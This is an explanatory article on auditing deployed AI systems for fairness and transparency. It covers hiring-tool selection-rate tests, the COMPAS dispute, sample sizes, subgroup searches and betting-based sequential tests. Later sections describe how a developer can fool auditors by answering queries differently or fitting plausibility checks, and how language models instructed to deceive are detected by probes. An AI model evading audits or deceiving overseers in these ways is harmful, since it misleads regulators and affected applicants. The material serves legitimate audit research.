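# Auditing the fairness and transparency of deployed AI systems, and the incentives to maintain them

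## What an ethics audit checks, and who is involved

An ethics audit is a structured check of an AI system against a stated ethical standard, and it reports the result. The standard may come from a law, an industry code or the developer's own publicity. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that American car regulation works similarly, with one federal agency testing vehicles against safety rules and another checking the fuel economy figures that manufacturers publish. An ethics audit checks ethical properties, which are ethically required features of the system's behaviour or documentation, such as equal treatment of groups or disclosure of how decisions are made. Systems differ in auditability, the degree to which a system and its surroundings allow an auditor to reach a justified verdict. Anyone can send questions to a public chatbot, but a scoring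 model that runs inside a personnel department, with no record of the applicants' sex or race, is much harder to judge. Diakopoulos (2026) insists in *Auditing AI Behavior* that a verdict changes nothing unless a regulator, a court or a customer acts on it.

Suppose, for example, that a software firm trains a model on past hiring records and sells it to an employer to screen job applicants. The model scores each application. Applicants above a cut-off go forward to interview, and the rest are rejected. In its brochure, the firm promises that the tool is fair and transparent.

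### From "fair" to a testable statement

The brochure's promise is too vague to test as written. In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) analyze a similar requirement that a loan system "must ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". It doesn't specify whether approval rates or error rates should be equal, and "financial background" could mean income, employment history or address. They want whoever writes a requirement to specify whom it protects, which characteristics should not affect the decision, which may affect it even if they disadvantage some group (a driving test may exclude blind applicants), and which definition of fairness applies.

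To turn the brochure's promise about the hiring tool into a claim that can be tested, an auditor has to specify the groups, the decision, the measure, the threshold and the period. For example, the claim could be that "among all applicants to this employer in 2026, the rate at which the tool sends women forward to interview is at least four-fifths of the rate for men."

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between them, is ten percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. *§ 5-300 Definitions*, part of New York City's rules for mandatory audits of hiring tools, defines this ratio. For tools that produce only scores, it replaces the selection rate with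 the share of each group that scores above the median.

Raising the cut-off can make an employer look fairer if it reports the gap, but less fair if it reports the ratio. If only 10 men and 5 women advance under the higher cut-off, for example, the gap narrows to five points while the ratio drops to 0.5.

The threshold in the example comes from the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that dates from 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, generally treats a selection rate "less than" four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC regulations, 2024 edition). A ratio of exactly 0.8 therefore passes. If 39 women had advanced instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

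The result should not depend so much on a single applicant, and the regulations allow for this. A larger difference may not count where the numbers are small, and a smaller one may count where it is statistically and practically significant. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but at the small firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the finding and make men the disadvantaged group. The 50-and-40 example is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the tool actually advanced men and women at the same rate, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more about 16 times in 100, on a standard test for comparing two proportions. With 1,000 applicants of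 each sex and the same rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times.

A low ratio also does not prove discrimination in law. American courts have generally declined to treat four-fifths as decisive, as Raghavan and Kim show, and such statistics are only the first step in a case. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well. Federal agencies are also moving to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressed employers towards racial discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to complete its rescission of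 the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The statute that lets workers challenge practices with unequal effects remains in force, and auditors can still calculate the ratio with or without a federal threshold.

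The choice of groups, decision and period matters just as much. A tool can pass for women as a whole and fail for Hispanic women. An auditor may examine the tool alone or the whole process from application to job offer. The federal guidelines favour the whole process, and if it shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually look at its parts. An employer whose interviewers favour women could therefore offset a tool that screens out too many of them, but the women screened out would still miss the interview. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* forbids employers to keep using a tool once its last audit is more than a year old, but an employer with few applicants may need several years of records to get meaningful results.

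The best-known dispute in the field was over which measure of fairness to use. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair by another measure, because its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. The two sides could both be right in their calculations because they used different definitions of fairness, and no one had chosen a definition beforehand.

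Some definitions of fairness compare individuals rather than group rates. Individual fairness, in the sense Ramadan and colleagues use, requires the same decision for any two people whose data differ only in a protected characteristic such as sex. An auditor can look for violations with a correspondence test, which submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. A tool may pass that test and still have a poor impact ratio, because other information can stand in for the characteristic. Ramadan and colleagues cite Amazon's delivery software, which in 2016 excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities from a free-delivery service, although ethnicity was not among its inputs. In hiring, a tool that penalises gaps in employment might disadvantage mothers in the same way.

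Selection rates don't show whether the tool picks good employees. A lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1, even though it ignores qualifications. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that civil rights law requires any screening device to measure what the job requires, which an auditor who computes only selection rates has not checked.

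### Two senses of transparency

"Transparent" can mean that the provider discloses how the system works in general, or that someone can explain a particular decision to the person it affects. A firm can do well at one and badly at the other.

Disclosure about the system includes its purpose, training data, known limits and test results. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has a category called "instructions for use", the information a provider gives its customers about a system's intended purpose and proper use. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the documents exist and cover what they should. Checking whether they are true is harder. When the social media company X published the structure of its recommendation system, outsiders could see that half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. But Cen and Alur, who give this example,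 add that models with exactly the same structure can behave differently once trained. If the hiring firm's documents give an impact ratio of 0.95, the auditor has to recompute the figure from applications and outcomes to verify it.

Explanations of single decisions matter to applicants who want to know why they were rejected. Burrows warns of systems that turn away qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. An auditor would check whether rejected applicants receive a reason, and then whether it was the real one. If a rejection letter cites less than three years' experience, for example, the auditor can resubmit the same application with four years. If the score hardly changes, the stated reason was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

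### Who builds, who uses and who audits

The software firm in the example is the provider and the employer is the deployer, as the AI Act defines those terms on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its authority. An employer that builds its own screening tool is both. When the two are separate organisations, each controls part of the outcome. The employer lowered the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.5 by raising the cut-off, without any change to the provider's model, so an audit of the model alone would have missed the drop. The firm may also have built its product on another company's language model, in which case, Diakopoulos notes, an auditor may need access to more than one organisation.

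In a first-party audit, the developer audits its own product. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a contractor or a customer, such as a consultancy that the software firm hires or the employer testing the tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is someone who neither builds nor uses the system, such as a regulator or a university research group.

Writers do not apply these labels consistently, especially to paid consultants. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as a third-party example, but Facebook engaged the auditor, so the stricter definition would make it a second-party audit. An auditor described as "independent" may also be hired by the organisation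 it audits. New York City's rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone with an employment relationship with the companies concerned or a financial interest in them. Cen and Alur nevertheless class the auditor under that law as external, their word for an outsider whom the audited organisation hires. Readers of an audit report can learn more from finding out who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication.

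Those arrangements affect results. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of HireVue, which sells hiring tools, by the consultancy ORCAA as a case where the company's control over publication made it less clear to the public what the audit had found. They also observe that internal auditors focus mainly on the concerns of regulators and customers. Developers of policing software put the needs of the police ahead of those of the neighbourhoods the police patrol. The customers of a company that sells hiring tools are employers, not the applicants who are rejected.

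Outsiders are freer to criticise but usually see less of the system. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, for example by submitting made-up applications and collecting the scores. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal values or its weights, the numbers set during training. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and then examining every component. Intermediate arrangements, often called grey-box, let the auditor see, for example, the probabilities behind an output. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside evaluators have grey-box access, and independent researchers and civil society groups have only black-box access.

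Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Training data alone is not enough, because the same data can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, while outputs are evidence about the model being audited. They also say the results of such tests are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters can behave differently for an auditor. That claim is too strong, because it holds only if the auditor queries the same system, with the same settings, that real applicants face. An auditor also cannot learn from black-box tests what the developers intended or how carefully they worked, and much American law depends on intent.

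### Why a check before release does not settle the matter

Testing before release lets the auditor try rare or extreme cases that have not yet occurred, and stop a bad tool before it rejects anyone. But the result describes only one version of the tool on one set of test applications. Vadlamani and colleagues list what changes after release: the population shifts, users adapt to the system's outputs, people find uses the developer did not plan, and the model becomes part of a longer chain of software and human decisions that the test left out. In the hiring case, the employer may advertise in new places and draw different applicants. Applicants learn which phrases score well. Recruiters who were supposed to treat the score as advice may stop reading the low-scoring applications.

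Ramadan and colleagues give a banking example of a problem the longer chain can cause. One model lawfully uses nationality to estimate money-laundering risk. A second model uses that risk score to set credit limits, so nationality indirectly affects the credit decision. Checking the two models separately could easily miss this.

Developers may also design systems just to pass the test. Raghavan and Kim worry about selection-rate comparisons, which are meant for finding discrimination after the fact, becoming targets during development. A firm can adjust its model until the ratio on its own test data reaches 0.8, but that result is weak evidence about an employer whose applicants differ from those in the test data. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning about engineered test results.

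The AI Act partly addresses change after release. It defines post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and review experience from the system's use. It also defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new population of applicants can change the impact ratio as much as a new model would, but it is not a modification of the system.

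### Who pays and who benefits

The software firm bears the cost of making its tool fair and keeping it fair, which includes better data, repeated testing, and perhaps a later launch or a lost sale. Most of the benefit goes to applicants, who neither choose the tool nor pay for it. The employer, who does pay, gains something from lower legal risk and better hires, but cannot easily tell whether the tool is fair because it sees only the shortlist, not the good candidates the tool wrongly rejected. A careless firm can make the same claims as a careful one, and if buyers cannot tell them apart, the careful firm has trouble charging for its extra work. Competition adds to the pressure, and Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race among AI developers in which those who only claim to take precautions may win in the short term, with harm to society later. An audit can help by showing buyers and regulators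 whether a tool is fair, but the firm that would have to open its system to the auditor often has the least to gain from a candid result.

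## Mathematical results on what testing can establish

Even when a developer cooperates fully, arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude from a system's decisions. For example, more data would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

### Why COMPAS passed one test and failed another

ProPublica had unusually good evidence. Its journalists used a public records request to obtain scores and later histories for individual defendants (*Access Denied*, 2025). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed those records, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The records included each defendant's score, from 1 to 10, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

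ProPublica set the cut-off for high risk at 4. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. Northpointe measured the share of high-risk defendants who went on to reoffend, which was similar for both groups. Some critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at 7 too.

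Four quantities, calculated separately for each group, explain the pattern. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the figure Northpointe relied on. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

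In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Those correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the formula implies that their false positive rates differ. For example, if both groups have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the false positive rate is 40% in a group with a base rate of 50% and about 17% in a group with a base rate of 30%.

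| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a flag | 300 | 180 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The developer can equalize the false positive rates only by creating another disparity between the groups. It could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders, against 40% in the second group. Or it could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40% by flagging 160 more people who will not reoffend. A flag would then be right 60% of the time in the first group and 39% in the second. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

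In the Broward County records, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova cites similar results from about the same time by Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved a version for scores instead of cut-offs, and by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who reached the same conclusion as Chouldechova.

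The theorem does not determine which measure to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the choice depends on how much a mistake harms the person who suffers it. An auditor can still report every measure, so readers can see which one the developer left out.

In hiring, the auditor often can't calculate these error rates. Broward County's records showed what happened to defendants with low scores as well as high ones, but nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The auditor can calculate selection rates without that information, which is partly why so much of the theory below uses the demographic parity gap.

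### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose the hiring tool really advances 50% of men and 45% of women. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal. The usual formula for the number of cases per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual decisions vary, and 0.05 is the gap. Because the gap is squared, small gaps require many more cases to detect. A ten-point gap takes about 385 cases per group, and a one-point gap about 39,000. An audit of 100 men and 100 women would detect a true ten-point gap only about three times in ten.

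Random sampling requires even more cases when one of the groups is a small minority. To collect 1,560 cases from a group that is 2% of the population, an auditor has to draw about 78,000 at random. Using every majority case in the sample, instead of just 1,560 of them, adds precision and roughly halves the number needed, to about 40,000. An auditor who can choose whom to sample, or write the test applications, needs only about 3,100 in total, but one who has to work from an employer's real applicants usually can't reduce the sample this way.

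A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the audit was too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) covers a different technique, detecting bias in a language model's internal representations, but its advice also applies to fairness audits. Auditors should choose the smallest effect they care about before they start, calculate the sample size needed to detect it, and report a null result from a smaller sample as underpowered.

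### Groups within groups

Suppose a hiring tool advances every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. If the four groups are the same size, the tool advances half of each sex and half of each race, so separate audits by sex and by race would both find perfect parity. Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) and proposed requiring parity for every subgroup in a large collection, such as all those defined by combinations of protected characteristics.

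Such collections grow fast. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 exact combinations, and about 59,000 groups if each characteristic can also be left out of the description. Many of these groups will be too small to supply the sample sizes given above. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 1,000 comparisons on a perfectly fair tool would yield about 50 apparent violations.

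Real audits can fall between these two problems. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tested how a recommendation algorithm responded to demographic signals from artificial users. For left-leaning content, the average effects over all users were indistinguishable from zero. But of 252 separate estimates for particular user types, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. A joint test also rejected the hypothesis that all users got the same treatment. Some effects were therefore probably real and cancelled out in the average, but the results don't show which of the 26 they were.

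Searching the subgroups is a hard computation even with unlimited data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports Kearns and colleagues' main result, that auditing subgroup fairness is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts outcomes slightly better than guessing, even if no available rule fits them well. If the tool treats some subgroup differently, knowing whether a person belongs to it helps to predict the decision. In the other direction, a rule that helps to predict the decision points to a subgroup that the tool treats differently.

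Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, so no known method is guaranteed to find a mistreated subgroup quickly. Ordinary machine learning methods often find one anyway. Kearns and colleagues used such methods in a 2019 follow-up and found that when common techniques had made a model fair for each characteristic separately, it was often still unfair to groups defined by combinations of characteristics. If a heuristic search finds a violation, anyone can confirm it, but a search that finds none is little evidence that the model is fair.

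### Choosing better questions

Random sampling wastes queries when the auditor could work out many of the answers from earlier ones. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants by years of experience and advances everyone above some cut-off. An auditor who knows this can ask about the middle applicant in the ranking, then the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. Ten queries are enough to find the cut-off, which determines all 1,000 decisions and therefore the exact selection rate of every group.

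Active auditing generalises this trick. In Yan and Zhang's 2022 version, the auditor knows what type of model the developer uses and keeps track of every model of that type that fits the answers so far. The auditor chooses the queries that best separate candidates with a large demographic parity gap from those with a small one, and stops when all the remaining candidates have nearly the same gap. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues point out two drawbacks in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). Yan and Zhang tested their practical algorithm only on simple linear models and small datasets, and they proved that working out how many queries the best strategy would save is computationally intractable.

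*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to large language models, which are too complex for an auditor to list all the candidates. Instead, the auditor trains two copies of BERT, a small language model, to imitate the audited model's known scores. One copy is trained to show the largest fairness gap that still fits those scores, and the other the smallest. The gap is how much better a model ranks positive examples above negative ones for one group than for the other. The auditor then queries the audited model on the texts where the two copies disagree most, retrains them and repeats.

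On a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately made very biased, the active method needed 144 queries on average to come within 0.02 of the true gap, while sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. In a more realistic test, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini guessed occupations from short biographies of men and women, the active method needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the advantage on the biographies was smaller, at 148 queries against 212, and the active method did worse than simple sampling over the first hundred or so queries.

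The query counts also make the method look somewhat better than it would in a real audit. They record when the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, which the researchers could measure because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely on the interval between the two copies. That interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time on the hate-speech data, but less often on the biographies, because BERT approximates GPT-4.1-mini poorly. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise treating the interval in such cases as a working estimate without a guarantee. The method also needs a lot of computing, and correct labels and group membership for tens of thousands of texts, so it mainly suits auditors whose bottleneck is the cost of queries.

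Active methods may also help with the subgroup problem. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes an auditor that estimates the disparity and identifies the kinds of input where it is largest, so a human investigator knows where to look.

### Auditing by betting

The sample-size formula assumes that the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once. People who monitor a tool in use would rather check each week and stop as soon as they have enough evidence. With an ordinary test, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so someone who checks often enough will eventually find a statistically significant gap in a fair tool. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) reports that repeated testing without a correction on credit and census data produced a false alarm rate far above the nominal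 one.

Their alternative treats the audit as a series of bets against the tool's fairness. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before seeing each pair of decisions, one for a man and one for a woman, the auditor stakes a fraction of the money on the man doing better. A 20% stake multiplies the money by 1.2 if only the man advances and by 0.8 if only the woman does. The money stays the same if both get the same result.

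If the tool is fair, the game is fair, and the auditor's expected wealth stays at one. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, because if more than 5% of auditors could reach 20 and stop there, the average wealth across all auditors would exceed one. An auditor who declares the tool unfair when their wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check the results and whenever they choose to stop.

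If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, an auditor staking 20% reaches 20 after roughly 300 pairs on average. A five-point gap takes about 1,200 pairs, even with the best stake for that gap, 10%. Chugg and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected waiting time grows roughly with one over the square of the gap, as in the fixed-size test. Betting lets the auditor stop early when the gap is large, but small gaps still require many pairs.

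An auditor who staked half the money each time would tend to lose it, even against the tool with the ten-point gap, because the losses would outweigh the more frequent wins. Nobody knows the right stake beforehand, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it automatically from past results, and let the bet switch sides if women turn out to be doing better. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) instead divides the starting money among many different stakes and adds up the winnings. It uses the test to check whether customers who pay an AI provider for more reasoning effort get better answers, so the same mathematics can be used to test a provider's claims about service as well as fairness.

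Tests based on betting can also detect unfairness that begins partway through an audit. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues ran a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The test detected the switch without raising its false alarm rate. Detection is guaranteed only if the unfairness persists, so a model that is unfair for a month and then becomes fair again may go undetected.

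The auditor can also allow a tolerance, which matters because few standards require exact equality. The difficulty of catching a violation then depends on the difference between the gap and the tolerance. A tool with a six-point gap and a five-point tolerance is about as hard to catch as one with a one-point gap and no tolerance.

One weakness is that losing bets do not prove fairness, because the auditor may not have seen enough cases. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a sequential test that can stop with a verdict of either compliance or violation once the evidence for one of them is strong enough. The paper also finds that seeing more of the model's output, such as scores in addition to decisions, speeds up some audits but not others.

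### Pooling evidence from many people

A rejected applicant knows of only one decision. If many applicants report their outcomes to a shared database, a pattern may appear, but people who complain are not a random sample. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. If women are 40% of applicants but file 70% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

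How well that reflects actual harm depends on who tends to report it. If the auditor can assume that no group over-reports harm by more than 25% relative to the average, then women's true rate of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The auditor can't confirm this assumption from the reports alone. It is also less safe for hiring than for medicine, since applicants who never see the shortlist may not realise that anything went wrong.

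Dai and colleagues tested the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They ran a betting test on the reports in order of arrival, looking for groups with more than twice their expected share. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, so this shows how fast the method can locate the affected group once someone suspects a particular harm.

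Testing 29 groups at once raised the winnings needed for a verdict from 10 units to 290. Because winning bets compound, this higher threshold delayed the verdicts only slightly. However, when two groups suffer the same relative level of harm, the test detects it sooner in the larger group, so minorities again wait longest for a verdict.

Organisations that cannot share their sensitive records can also pool evidence about a model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals, employers or civil society organisations in this position. Each one queries the model with its own cases and shares four numbers: how many people it asked about from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision.

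The participants have to add up these counts instead of averaging their local gaps. Suppose one employer has 90 male and 10 female applicants and the tool advances 60% of each group, while a second has 10 men and 90 women and the tool advances 20% of each. Each employer's gap is zero, but over all applicants, 56% of men and 24% of women advance. The pooled gap of 32 percentage points is the correct demographic parity gap for the whole population, but it may reflect where women apply more than how the tool treats them, so an auditor should publish both the pooled and local gaps.

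Pooling is also open to fraud, because participants can't check one another's counts. In one simulation, two dishonest auditors among 20 honest ones were enough to make a clearly biased model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore limit how much each participant can contribute per round, and give less weight to participants whose new figures don't fit their own earlier ones. They don't compare participants with the majority, because that would penalise honest auditors who serve unusual populations.

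With this defence, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair even when 49% of the participants were dishonest, though nearly fair models remained easier to disguise. The dishonest participants in the simulation did not coordinate, and they kept changing their figures to cancel out the honest ones. A check against a participant's own history would not detect someone who reported the same false rates from the first round onwards.

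### When the answers may not be honest

Everything so far assumes that the model the auditor queries also makes the real decisions, but a developer may answer auditors differently from users. Godinot and colleagues study a fairly mild form of this, in which the developer answers truthfully during the audit but may afterwards switch to any other model of the same type that would have given the same answers. They ask how much this switch could change the fairness gap.

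It could not move at all for the tool with a simple cut-off on experience, because ten answers fix every decision that tool makes. Godinot and colleagues proved that no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling at the other extreme, where the type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. In that case, the auditor can't use an answer about one applicant to predict the others, so earlier answers don't help in choosing the next question.

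Random sampling does not protect the auditor much either. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and the auditor queries 500 of each and finds that half of both groups advance. If the developer keeps those 1,000 decisions but can change the other 9,000 freely, each group's overall rate could end up anywhere from 5% to 95%. The audit would still give a good estimate of the rates at the time it was done, but it would hardly limit what the rates could be under a later model.

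Real models fall between these extremes, and modern ones are very flexible. Godinot and colleagues measured flexibility by how well a type of model can fit random labels, and in their experiments on tabular data, more flexible types left more room for manipulation. Their result concerns an auditor who sees only decisions. It does not cover an auditor with deeper access, or a developer bound to a single model by a cryptographic proof. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found in experiments that deeper access mattered more than extra data for detecting manipulation.

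An auditor without those advantages needs outside knowledge to compare the answers with. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with no external reference cannot detect manipulated answers, and that a trusted second source can make detection possible, depending on how closely it matches the real system.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) works out what kind of prior knowledge helps an auditor. The auditor checks whether a model's answers are both fair and plausible, meaning close enough to what a competent model would say. The paper proves that if the developer knows how the auditor judges plausibility, for example because the auditor uses a public dataset, the developer can always choose answers that pass both checks. Some model must be both fair and plausible, since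 otherwise the auditor could have failed the developer without asking anything. The developer can pass by imitating that model.

A private set of cases with known correct answers works better. The developer does not know which answers will look suspicious, so its best strategy is to change as few of its real decisions as it can to make them appear fair. The auditor measures how much the answers differ from the correct ones and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set tolerance.

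Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of detection under the simplifying assumption that every plausible model is equally likely. The chance is zero if the correct answers have no gap between the groups, because making the decisions look fair then never moves them further from the correct answers. It approaches certainty as the distance between the correct answers and the nearest fair set of answers approaches the tolerance. An auditor can therefore catch more manipulation by tightening the tolerance, but if it is too tight, an honest developer with a mediocre model will appear to be manipulating the audit.

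## Laboratory experiments on access and on explanations

Auditors of a deployed hiring tool seldom learn whether their conclusions were right. In laboratory experiments, researchers can check an auditor's conclusions because they built the model or planted the fault themselves. They have used such experiments to study how much access to a model's internals an auditor needs, and whether the reasons a model gives for its decisions can be trusted.

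Auditors want to look inside models, but companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues point out that an auditor also needs data and computing power. They measured whether more of these could make up for less access to the model.

### How the access experiment worked

The auditor in their experiments is a small neural network, which they call a probe, that learns the audit task from examples with known answers. The researchers train the probe with a set amount of access, data and computing power, then test it on cases it has not seen. They repeat this across a grid of combinations of these amounts, with 64 runs for each combination.

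At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's decision. At the next level, it also receives the raw score behind the decision. Later levels give it the hidden layers, which are the stages of intermediate numbers through which a neural network turns an input into an output. The order runs from the layer nearest the output to the layer nearest the input. Data means the number of queries, and computing power means the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe.

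If two combinations of access and number of queries give equally good audits, a regulator could accept either. For example, a company that refused to reveal its hidden layers might have to answer ten times as many queries instead. This only works for tasks where extra queries can replace access, and the experiment shows that the extent to which they can varies a lot from task to task.

### Three audits with known answers

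For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. During training they rewarded or penalised the gap between two groups to produce classifiers with a wide range of gaps. The probe had to estimate a classifier's demographic parity gap using 4 to 100 queries, half from each group.

With a reasonably large probe, extra queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees. The benefit of computing power comes partly from the set-up, because the probe had to learn from examples what to calculate, whereas a human auditor can subtract one selection rate from another.

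Access mattered much more for detecting substituted answers. In a hiring example, the auditor asks about one applicant, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to another applicant who is as similar as possible but got the opposite decision. The probe has to distinguish these swapped responses from honest ones.

Goyal and colleagues score this task by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two swapped responses score 0.9 and 0.5, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly, all but 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. An auditor can't learn from the AUROC what score should be high enough to flag a response, or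 how many honest developers would be wrongly flagged.

A probe given only the decision scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had, because a "yes" looks the same for every applicant. Averaged over the other resources, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. This brought the score to about 0.69, although the average includes probes with very little data. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it contains details of the applicant that later layers have lost. Extra queries helped little beyond about 100 per model.

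The simulated developer's deception was fairly simple, though, because it handed over the model's real internal values for the substitute applicant. Goyal and colleagues expect that many layers of internals would be harder to fake than a single decision. This is plausible, but their experiment did not include a developer who tried to fake internals.

The lie-detection task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, after an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe could not see that instruction and had to pick out the lies. A wrong reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered that statement correctly. The average scores show how access and data traded off:

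| Transcripts available to the auditor | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

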